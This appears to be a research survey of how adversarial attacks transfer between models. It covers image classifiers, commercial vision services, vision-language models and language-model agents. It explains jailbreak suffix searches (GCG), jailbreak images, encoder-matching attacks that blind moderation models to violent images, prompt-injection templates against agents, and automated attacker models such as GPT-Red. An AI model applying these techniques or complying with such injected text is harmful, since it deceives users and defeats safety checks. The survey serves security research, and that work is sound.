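Some perturbations need no source model. Tramèr and colleagues averaged all the 3s and all the 7s, took the difference between the two averages, and shifted each digit along that difference towards the other class. People could still read the digits, though some showed a faint trace of the other digit. A linear model's accuracy fell from 98% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from nearly 100% to 76%. The direction of the shift came entirely from the data, and all three models trained on that data were somewhat sensitive to it.

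Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this into a general theory. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is robust if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ that the budget allows:

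$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A feature can be useful for classifying images but easily disrupted by small changes to the pixels. The shape of a cat's ears is useful and survives such changes. A faint texture that happens to be more common in cat photographs may be just as useful, but a small change can erase or reverse it. Training rewards accuracy regardless of which kind of feature produces it, so a model will use both. On this view, an adversarial example works by changing the fragile features, and it transfers because other models have learned the same features from the same kind of data.

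To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong to a person. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each image, they picked a different class by a fixed rule, such as "dog" for every cat, and used a targeted attack to make an ordinary classifier assign the image to that class. Then they changed the label to match. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on normal photographs with their normal labels.

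If the new classifier had learned only what people see, it would have called every real cat a dog and scored close to zero. It got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for the same classifier trained on the original data. In a second version, which used a randomly chosen new class for each image, the score was 63.3%. The perturbations must therefore have carried real information about what cats and dogs look like, which a second network can learn even though people can't see it.

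In a further test, of the link to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five different designs on the mislabelled set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original classifier. The theory predicts this result, though five designs is a small sample.

### The published objections

The journal *Distill* published two replies in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the attack also leaves faint traces of features that people do see, and that the new classifier learned from those. He trained a linear model on the mislabelled images using only features that he could prove robust. With the randomly chosen labels, the model classified 23.5% of real photographs correctly, so such traces explain part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, but that is the original paper's result for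 a different dataset.) With the fixed rule, the model scored 6.8%, worse than guessing, so such traces don't explain the 43.7%.

The other reply, Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), undermines the original paper's title more than its argument about transfer. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that make one network give a chosen wrong label while ten other networks of the same design still give the right one. With the same limit on how much each pixel could change, these examples fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary ones, but they fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary examples. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with them, the new classifier got only 2.5% of real photographs right. It had learned to associate the wrong labels with what the pictures visibly showed, as a person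 would have.

So some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network. Nakkiran also showed how such quirks can arise. He trained a network to tell all-white images from all-black ones, with a little noise in the pixels and one label in ten wrong. A simple classifier for this task can withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel. The network was also robust after one pass through the data, but memorising the wrong labels eventually made it so sensitive that a change of 0.01 flipped almost every answer.

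Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results and pointed out that they fit the theory. The examples that didn't transfer contained nothing that another model could learn, as one would expect if shared features cause transfer. The reply is convincing about transfer, even if one disagrees with the paper's title.

Two weaknesses remain. Nakkiran considers the definition of a fragile feature empty because every dataset has features that meet it, and Ilyas and colleagues concede that it doesn't fully capture what they mean. The size of the effect also depends on the attack. When Nakkiran used ordinary per-pixel perturbations, the new classifier matched the true labels on 23.7% of real photographs and the shifted labels on 40.4%, so it had relied more on features people can see than on fragile ones.

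### What goes on inside the models

Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that adversarial examples arise from how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, and an attacker can combine many of these small effects, much as in the linear example. In toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 units, more overlap made the network easier to attack, and training on adversarial examples reduced the overlap. But these experiments measured the robustness of single models. Superposition would explain transfer only if separately trained networks also overlapped their features in similar ways.

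There is some evidence that networks work quite differently internally. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared ordinary attacks, which alter an image's pixels, with attacks that alter the values at one of a classifier's internal layers. Both kinds fooled the classifier they were made for. The pixel attacks could also fool other classifiers, but the internal attacks transferred little or not at all. Two networks may therefore respond to the same patterns in an image but encode them differently, so that an internal change that fools one has little or no effect on the other.

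### Which source models transfer best

If attacks transfer poorly from a complex source model, stopping its training early might help. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved copies of each source model during training and crafted examples on them. On CIFAR-10, the best copies of one small network came from between the 20th and 40th pass through the data, less than halfway to its best accuracy. Momentum attacks made on an undertrained copy cut the accuracy of a separately trained network of the same design to 2.2%, compared with 15.6% for attacks made on the finished model. For every attack method but one, the best stopping point was the same for all targets, so an attacker can find it by testing on their own models.

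The gain was smaller on ImageNet. With one source design, undertraining cut a target's accuracy from 17% to 5%, but with MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, it made almost no difference and sometimes weakened the attack slightly.

A more awkward finding concerns adversarial training, the standard defence, which trains a model on adversarial examples. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, crafted examples on four network designs and tested them on eight larger ones, using versions of every design with and without adversarial training. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack with a budget of 16/255, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

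| Source model | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Sources are best compared within each column, where the targets are the same. Examples made on adversarially trained sources transfer better in both columns, and far better when the targets were also adversarially trained. The 13% and 27% are harder to compare with each other because adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on unaltered images somewhat.

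Robust models are probably better sources because a large perturbation budget can also damage robust features, and these models have little else to rely on. An attack on a robust model must therefore change patterns that nearly every model uses. Awad and colleagues offer a similar explanation. It would resolve the apparent conflict with Ilyas and colleagues, whose account suggests that a robust model should be a poor source because it has stopped using fragile features. However, a smoother loss could produce the same result, and the table's results fit both explanations. A developer who publishes a robust model also gives attackers a better source.

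### Weaknesses inherited from a shared encoder

The source and target models can also share a part, because many products start from the same public encoder, a network that turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers describing its content. The developer adds a small classifier on top and trains only the classifier. The finished model is $g(h(x))$, where $h$ is the public encoder and $g$ is the private classifier.

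The attacker has $h$ and doesn't need $g$. They alter an image $x$ until the encoder gives it the same numbers as some other image $z$. Then

$$h(x') = h(z) \quad \Rightarrow \quad g(h(x')) = g(h(z))$$

for every possible $g$. Any product built on that encoder will treat the altered image as if it were $z$, whatever labels it uses. This also gets round the problem that internal attacks don't transfer, because here the two models share the same internal code.

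*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) used this approach against classifiers built on public models, including face recognition systems. In practice, the match is only approximate, and it gets worse if the developer also retrains the encoder's layers. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) targeted CLIP-style encoders, which learn from images paired with captions, and produced single perturbations that work across many images, models and tasks.

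### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

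Transfer matters to anyone who uses one model to check another, because an example that fools the first may well fool the second. Several products may also run on the same underlying model, in which case agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

Shared mistakes on ordinary data don't prove that adversarial examples will transfer between two models, because an attacker looks for examples that nobody would produce by accident. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 inputs in the linear example are always zero in ordinary data, like the black border around a handwritten digit. Two models with the same weights on the other 100 inputs will give identical answers on all ordinary data, including identical mistakes. But training had no reason to make the remaining 900 weights positive or negative, so their signs agree only about half the time. Overall, the signs agree on 55% of the inputs, and an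 attack that moves the source's score by 1.0 moves the target's by only 0.1.

Adversarial examples can also transfer between models that share few mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues' linear and quadratic models each misclassified fewer than 2% of ordinary digits, yet most adversarial examples transferred between them. Finding out whether an attack on one language model works on another requires crafting it on the first and testing it on the second.

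## How often does transfer work against real image and vision-language systems?

One experiment can produce several transfer rates, depending on which images the researcher counts. If someone alters 100 images and the target model mislabels 45 of them, the transfer rate is 45%. If ten of the altered images fooled neither the source model nor the target, excluding them raises the rate to 45 out of 90, or 50%. If the target had already mislabelled ten of the 45 before they were altered, excluding those instead lowers the rate to 35 out of 90, or 39%.

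Success rates also depend on the choice of images. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) attacked six commercial models that can describe pictures. Their attack succeeded 75.0% of the time on 1,000 pairs of images and 85.5% of the time on a set of 100 pairs. Two older attacks also did ten points better on the smaller set, so those 100 pairs were probably easier. A rate measured on 100 images also has a margin of error of eight or nine points either way.

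The perturbation budget can have a larger effect. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised average success on six commercial models from 47.7% to 81.4%. Preprocessing lowers success, and a service may compress or shrink an image before passing it to the model. On the 100 pairs, Jia and colleagues found that saving the images as JPEG files lowered success from 85.5% to 80.3%. Replacing each pixel with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%. Success also depends on how similar the source and target are, as the previous section explained.

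### Ten attempts at 10%

A low rate doesn't protect a system much if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.1$ and ten attempts, this is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

Attempts are rarely independent, though. Suppose that one image in ten yields examples that transfer 91% of the time, while the other nine yield examples that transfer 1% of the time. The average is still 10%. An attacker who must make all ten examples from one given image succeeds only 19% of the time, because the image is usually a bad one and further attempts hardly help. If the attacker can instead make one example from each of ten different images, the chance of success goes back to about 65%.

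Results on real images are somewhat similar. In Katzir and Elovici's experiment with handwritten digits, 8% of untargeted examples transferred on average. Examples made from most digits rarely or never transferred, and very few digits yielded examples that transferred at least 80% of the time.

### Can an attacker tell which example will transfer?

Katzir and Elovici's results are less clear-cut than their conclusion that nobody can in practice predict whether a particular example will fool a particular hidden model, and that transfer therefore poses little threat to real systems.

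Katzir and Elovici repeated the experiment on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, again varying only the networks' random starting parameters. On average, 36% of untargeted examples and 23% of targeted ones transferred. They then crafted matching sets of examples on two source models with identical attack settings, and checked whether an example's success depended on its source. For untargeted examples, the two sources gave the same result 80% of the time. Agreement fell to 27% after they left out examples that had fooled no target, which they take as evidence that success is unpredictable. But the examples they left out are those that failed from both sources, and predicting these failures would help an attacker decide which images to give up on.

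The variation in the CIFAR-10 results also suggests that transfer can be predicted. Katzir and Elovici measured each example's success rate over 100 targets and report a standard deviation of 0.45 across examples. Success rates that average 0.36 can't have a standard deviation above 0.48, so if the reported figure is right, most examples must have fooled either nearly all the targets or hardly any. An attacker could then train a few networks of the same kind and test an example on them to estimate how likely it is to fool another.

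Testing adversarial examples on other models first only helps if those models resemble the target. When Katzir and Elovici tried their digit examples on random forests, the average success rate was 74%, compared with 8% on neural networks. The correlation between an example's success on networks and its success on forests was only 0.24, so an attacker who doesn't know what kind of model the target is would learn little from such testing.

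Their attack method also keeps examples very close to the source model's decision boundary, so an attacker who uses the whole perturbation budget should get higher transfer rates. Their broader conclusion holds for attackers who must succeed on every attempt, like the one at the airport camera, but not for a spammer who uploads thousands of images and can tolerate most of them failing.

### Commercial vision services in 2022

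Most academic experiments use a target model with the same list of labels as the source model. A commercial service has its own list and usually returns several labels, each with a confidence score. Amazon's Rekognition, for example, labelled a picture of a baseball "sports" with 91.7% confidence, "sphere" with 86.7% and "baseball" with 78.9%. All three labels are reasonable, but a test that checks only the top one would count this result as a mistake.

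Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, defined errors by listing by hand which of each service's labels were acceptable for each of ten classes of photograph. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Amazon and Google, and below 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which tend to give low scores. An untargeted attack succeeded if no acceptable label was left, and a targeted attack succeeded if the service returned the wrong label that the source model had given.

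They trained source models on about 5,000 photographs and tried 180 combinations of source model, training method and attack on 200 images, which produced 36,000 adversarial examples. Averaged over the attacks made on ResNet source models, untargeted success was 23.2% on Google, 19.3% on Baidu, 7.1% on Amazon and 6.4% on Alibaba. Targeted success was 10.0% on Google, 9.7% on Alibaba, 3.8% on Amazon and 2.9% on Baidu. (Alibaba's targeted rate can exceed its untargeted rate because a service can return the right label and the attacker's label together.)

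These averages are for an attacker who picks a method at random, and choosing a better method helps. The fast gradient sign method did about 12 percentage points better than attacks that search for the smallest possible change. Mao and colleagues also found that the total size of a change predicts success better than the largest change to any pixel, so two attacks with the same ε may not be equally strong.

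These rates are far below those that Papernot's group reported for Amazon and Google in 2016, but the earlier targets were digit classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so the difference doesn't show that either company improved its defences. Mao and colleagues chose the classes and acceptable labels themselves, so they also warn readers not to rank the services by these figures. Their definition of the untargeted rate also counts any images that a service would have got wrong without an attack.

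### Jailbreak images and false descriptions

A vision-language model answers questions about images. An encoder turns the image into numbers, a smaller network called a connector converts them into a form a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Two studies of transfer between such models seem to contradict each other. One found almost no transfer, while the other reported success rates above 90%.

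Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, wanted a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give harmful help that its developer trained it to refuse. They looked for a single image $x$ that would work with many harmful requests by minimising

$$-\sum_k \sum_n \log p_k(r_n \mid q_n, x)$$

Here $q_n$ is a harmful request, $r_n$ is a helpful answer to it, and $p_k$ is the probability that source model $k$ gives that answer when it sees the image. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, wanted a model to describe a picture $x$ as if it were a different picture $z$. They used no complete vision-language models as sources, only three public versions of CLIP's image encoder, $h_1$ to $h_3$, and maximised

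$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \cos\big(h_j(C(x+\delta)),\; h_j(C'(z))\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when an encoder's two lists of numbers point in the same direction. At each step, $C$ and $C'$ crop random pieces from the two images and enlarge them to full size. Most attacks failed without this cropping.

| | Schaeffer and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Harmful answers to many requests | Description of a different picture |
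| Source models | Complete vision-language models, alone or in groups of eight | Three image encoders |
| Targets | Open models | Commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic |
| Limit on the image | None beyond the valid range of pixel values | 16/255 per pixel |
| Success | Claude 3 Opus rates answers as harmful and helpful | Two descriptions score above 0.3 for similarity |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested jailbreak images on more than 40 models. Every image worked on the models it was made for, usually within 500 optimization steps, and jailbreaking eight models at once took no longer than jailbreaking one. But the images had little or no effect on any other model, even one that used the same encoder or the same language model.

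They then tried pairs of models where transfer should have been easy. When the target started from the same parameters as the source but was trained on some extra data, the attack raised its harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the source itself. When the target was the same model after three passes through the training data instead of one, the score rose from about 30% to about 40%. If the developer had first trained the connector by itself, the attack did not transfer. An attack optimized against eight close relatives of the target did transfer, with scores close to the maximum, but an attacker is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a commercial model.

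The difference in goals probably explains most of the contradiction. Any useful encoder has to distinguish a street market from a dog, so an image that three encoders represent as a market is likely to have a similar representation in a fourth. A jailbreak image doesn't have to resemble anything, because the optimisation finds whatever pixel values make one particular language model comply, and these depend on how the connector passes the image to that model. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect the connector, because changing how it was trained was enough to stop transfer. They say a better optimisation method might still find jailbreak images that transfer.

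Li and colleagues' headline rate holds for three OpenAI models, GPT-4o (95%), GPT-4.5 (95%) and o1 (94%). The same attack succeeded 78% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 29% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The similarity threshold of 0.3 is also low. In a stricter test, the researchers labelled each target picture with several keywords and checked how many appeared in GPT-4o's description of the altered image. More than half of the keywords appeared in 54% of cases, and all of them in 13%.

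### Tests on current models

In 2026, two groups repeated Li's attack on newer models and counted an attack as successful only if the similarity was about 0.5 or higher. Jia and colleagues measured success rates from 22% on GPT-5.4 to 54% on Claude Opus 4.8. Since both the models and the threshold had changed, we can't tell from these results how much of the fall from 95% came from better models. The ranking of the companies also reversed, with Claude models resisting the attack best in 2025 and worst in 2026, so there is little reason to call one company's models generally more robust.

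Newer attacks have regained much of the lost success rate. Jia and colleagues' attack matches small regions of the two pictures as well as the pictures as a whole. It succeeded 75.0% of the time on average across six commercial models, but the researchers had chosen its settings by testing on those same models. In August 2026, they ran a fairer test on five newer models. The attack succeeded 81% of the time on Gemini 3.7 Flash, 76% on Claude Opus 5, and between 56% and 61% on three versions of GPT-5.6. Nie and colleagues used the same three encoders as Li but matched the pictures at several of the encoders' later layers, not just the last. Their attack averaged 77.1% on ten commercial models.

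Both groups tested GPT-5.4 with 1,000 pairs of images and a budget of 16/255, and both also ran four older attacks on it.

| Attack on GPT-5.4 | Jia and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack (Li and colleagues) | 21.9% | 29.1% |
| FOA-Attack | 29.6% | 35.0% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 38.3% | 46.5% |
| MPCAttack | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| The group's own new attack | 67.2% | 77.2% |

In both columns, the new attack scores much higher than the older ones. Rates can be compared only within a column, even though the two tests look nearly identical. All four older attacks scored between 4 and 9 points higher in Nie's test. The groups drew their target pictures at random and used different source models for some of the older attacks. Much of Nie's ten-point lead in the last row could therefore come from the test rather than a better attack.

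*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports success rates of up to 93% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its program covers parts of an image, has an open model describe what is left, and concentrates the perturbation on the parts that change the description most when covered. When the program queries the target instead of the open model, the best rate rises to 97%, but this is no longer a pure transfer rate. Both figures are best results, so they shouldn't be compared with another group's average.

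These rates can't be compared with the 2022 results for vision services either, because a free-form description that resembles another picture is a different kind of error from a label missing from a fixed list. Still, targeted attacks are normally harder than untargeted ones, and they now succeed most of the time against commercial models.

An attack can do harm by making a model misdescribe an image, even without a jailbreak. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to check pictures for violence and other unsafe content. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% after it, while Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models described violent scenes as, for example, people walking near a wall. The test used general-purpose models, and a company's full moderation system may include other checks.

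Letting the model reason for longer didn't reliably protect it. On GPT-5.5, Nie's attack succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with a lot. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2025 and suggested that the reasoning happens only in text, after the encoder has already misread the image.

### From an image file to a printed picture

The researchers measured all of these rates by sending image files to a model, in some cases through a filter. An attacker who has to put a picture on a wall or a road sign has much less control over what the model receives. A printer can't reproduce every colour, and the camera captures the print from an angle, under whatever light there is. A shadow can easily change a pixel's brightness by more than 16/255.

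The digital tests offer only hints about how much this matters. The median filter that lowered Jia and colleagues' success rate by 25 points removes fine detail, as slight blur in a photograph does. The rate would probably fall further for printed examples, because blur, angle and lighting would affect them all at once. Jia and colleagues also varied the image's brightness and colour balance while crafting each example, to imitate different exposures and lighting. This raised their success rate from 67.5% to 85.5%, but they measured it on uploaded files, so it doesn't show whether the examples would still work when photographed in such light.

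An attacker can prepare an example for the camera by generating it under random transformations that imitate printing, rotation and shade, the same technique as Xie's random resizing. They can also use a visible pattern instead of a small perturbation, since people often ignore a sticker on a sign. But an attack on a hidden model still has to survive both the camera and the change of model. If 75% of examples transfer as files and half of those still work after being printed and photographed, 37.5% work overall.

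It is also unclear what counts as one attempt against a camera, because a car might photograph a sign 30 times as it approaches. Consecutive frames are nearly the same picture, so they tend to be misread or read correctly together. This makes the chance of at least one error lower than the 96% it would be if each frame had an independent 10% chance of being misread. Whether one misread frame does harm depends on the software that uses the labels, which might act on a single reading or wait until several frames agree.

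## Can attacks on language models be found automatically and reused?

A program attacking an image can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the loss rises, but one attacking a language model through text has to swap whole tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A gradient predicts the effect of very small changes, so it is much less reliable for predicting the effect of a swap. Trying every combination is also infeasible, since a list of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different strings of 20 tokens.

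Attackers also define the perturbation budget differently, usually as a limit on the number of tokens they add. The added text is often gibberish that any human reader would notice, but this is less of a problem for the attacker when an agent is processing someone's email unsupervised.

### Searching for the right tokens

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used the gradient to search for a suffix, a string added to the end of a harmful request that makes a chatbot comply when it would normally refuse. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts with 20 filler tokens. At each step, it uses the gradient to estimate how much each token in the model's vocabulary would lower the loss at each position, then shortlists the best 256 per position, giving 5,120 possible swaps. It picks 512 of these at random, runs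 the model on each to measure the real loss, and keeps the best. Over 500 steps, this takes about 256,000 runs of the model, whereas a typical image attack computes ten gradients.

An older method, AutoPrompt, differs from GCG mainly in that it chooses one position in advance and tests swaps only there. When the goal was to make the open chatbot Vicuna-7B output an exact harmful string, AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and GCG 88%.

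The gradient itself may contribute little. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran the same kind of search with randomly proposed tokens instead of the gradient's shortlist. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for the original. The comparison covered only one small model and two groups of tasks, but in those tests repeated testing seems to have accounted for most of the success.

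### One suffix for many requests and models

GCG minimises almost the same sum over requests and source models that Schaeffer and colleagues later used for jailbreak images, but it optimises a suffix instead of an image. Unlike their method, it targets only the opening words of a helpful answer, in which the model agrees and restates the request, because a model that has started to comply usually continues. Without the restatement, the search could find a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and do something harmless, and that response would also begin with "sure".

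Summing over 25 requests keeps the suffix from fitting just one of them, and summing over source models keeps it from fitting just one model, as in the image ensembles. The program adds each new request only when the suffix works on the earlier ones. It can add the models' gradients directly only if the models divide text into the same tokens.

Zou and colleagues used two sizes of Vicuna as source models, and added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot, for one suffix. They then tested 388 new harmful requests on commercial models from 2023.

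| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two made on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of four works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

Elsewhere, the same paper gives 53.6% for GPT-4. In the last row, the attacker had four tries per request, and the PaLM 2 figures also count a success if any of eight answers was harmful. Adding Guanaco as a source model made the attack work much more often against Claude 1 but slightly less often against GPT-4, so more source models are not always better. Zou and colleagues suspect that the suffixes did well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers.

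The suffixes also overfitted, as adversarial images do. Transfer improved during the first half of the search and then got worse, even though the loss on the source models never went back up.

### Where fixed text stops working

The attack proved less universal than the paper's title suggests. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated it on 13 open models and measured how much each suffix increased the share of harmful answers. The average increase was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes didn't transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 in either direction.

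The developers of the resistant models had all trained them for safety on preferences between answers, whereas the developers of most of the vulnerable models had only shown them examples of good answers. Even suffixes made by attacking the resistant models directly often failed. On Llama2-13B-Chat, they raised the share of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. For their main results, they used a different judge of harmfulness from Zou's group because they considered the earlier string-matching test brittle, so part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a success.

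*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) links transfer to a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activations associated with refusing. Requests that activate this pattern strongly are harder to jailbreak with a transferred suffix. Suffixes transfer better if they push the activations away from the refusal direction or shift them at right angles to it. Rewording requests to activate the pattern more strongly or more weakly also changed the success rate, which makes a causal link more likely.

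Those results concern chatbots, but Hofer and colleagues tested agents with simulated email, bank, travel and Slack accounts. The attacker plants an injection in something the agent will read, for example a calendar entry, and succeeds only if the agent takes the attacker's action, such as sending a particular email. Each injection was a plain-language instruction with 15 GCG tokens before it and 15 after. The researchers created the injections using Qwen3-4B, a small open model, kept only those that worked on it, and tested them unchanged on seven other models.

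| Target | Injection made for one task | Injection made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% each | below 2% each |

Size can't be the main obstacle to transfer, since the attacks still work on a Qwen model almost 60 times larger than the source but hardly ever on models from other companies. Injections made for many tasks did worse than more specialised ones on the source model but better on the other Qwen models, which again suggests that the specialised ones overfit.

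The experiment used only 20 combinations of user task and attacker's goal, and one source model. Hofer and colleagues expect that using several source models could raise the rates. They also cite a 2026 paper by Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, who used reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to train a program to write suffixes for injections, and reported high success on several leading commercial models. The table therefore shows that GCG strings from one small model rarely work on other companies' models, but leaves open whether other fixed text could.

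Attacks that people wrote against one company's model have quite often worked on another company's. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents running on 13 models. An attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. The organisers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B.

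Attacks transferred much better from hardened models to weaker ones than in the other direction. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who practises on an easy open model may therefore learn little about a hardened one. Awad and colleagues similarly found that adversarial images transferred best when they were generated using robust models.

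Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 did not beat all the other models every time, as they should have if models differed only in how strongly they resist attacks. This is weak evidence of model-specific weaknesses, because many attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten. The high transfer rates for the Opus attacks may also be inflated. Contestants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, so some attacks on Opus 4.5 may have begun as attacks on its competitors. The sample of 44 attacks is also small.

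Sixty-three nearly identical attacks used one template, which tells the agent that it is inside a simulation with a control panel. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers take this as a sign that language models share a weakness in how they learn to follow instructions.

### A reusable attack or a reusable attacker

In all the experiments above that tested transfer, the text stayed the same while the model changed. Many recent systems instead query the new model, see how it responds, and write a new attack for it. Let $A(m)$ be the text that attack method $A$ produces after working against model $m$. A transfer test measures how well $A(s)$, made on source model $s$, works on target model $t$. An adaptive attacker produces $A(t)$, and its success on $t$ shows how good the attacker is, but not whether any of its texts would work on other models.

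Reports of attacks that "generalise to new models" can mean either that the same text works on a new model or that an adaptive attacker can find a new text that does. In this report, "transfer" means only the first. As with images, a text that transfers needs no queries to the target, while an adaptive attacker has to query each target or a close copy of it. A text that is supposed to spread from agent to agent by itself can't be refined by testing it on the next agent first.

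People also adapt their attacks. In the competition, only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes on each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate, so Dziemian and colleagues saw no sign that persistence stopped working.

Language models can now find these attacks. Hofer and colleagues adapted a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which one model writes several injections, the target responds to each, and another model scores the responses. The attacker model then writes variations on the highest-scoring injections. With GPT-5 as the attacker, this method succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for GCG, even though GCG had full access to the target's parameters and this method had none. It took roughly 2.4 hours to produce an injection meant to work on many tasks, while GCG took about 22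 hours.

The same adaptive attacker succeeded only 4.7% of the time against GPT-5, but over four separate searches it succeeded at least once on 30% of the combinations of task and goal. It did better than the fixed strings, which stayed below 2%, though the two tests used different numbers of tasks.

The attacks that worked on GPT-5 were also worded differently. Qwen3-4B often followed text that simply claimed authority, sometimes on the first attempt, while GPT-5 tended to ignore such text or respond to the user with a question. Successful attacks on GPT-5 made the harmful action look like normal content of the document, or like a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task. A filter for commands to ignore earlier instructions would miss these attacks.

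Success depends heavily on the attacker model's ability. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with the weaker GPT-5-mini as the attacker, the success rate of injections meant for many tasks fell from 45.2% to 10.7% against Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 0.4% against GPT-5. The attacker models' safety training also interfered. GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write an attack, and sometimes wrote one that warned the target not to trust it.

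### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Hofer's attacker was an ordinary model with instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it had trained specifically as an attacker (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). The aim was to automate red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Most of GPT-Red's training concerned prompt injection.

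Under the threat model, GPT-Red can change one tool response, such as a search result or an email that the agent reads, or a few files without special privileges. It cannot change the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content where the attack will go. GPT-Red cannot read the parameters of the model it attacks, which OpenAI calls the defender, but it can query the defender a limited number of times.

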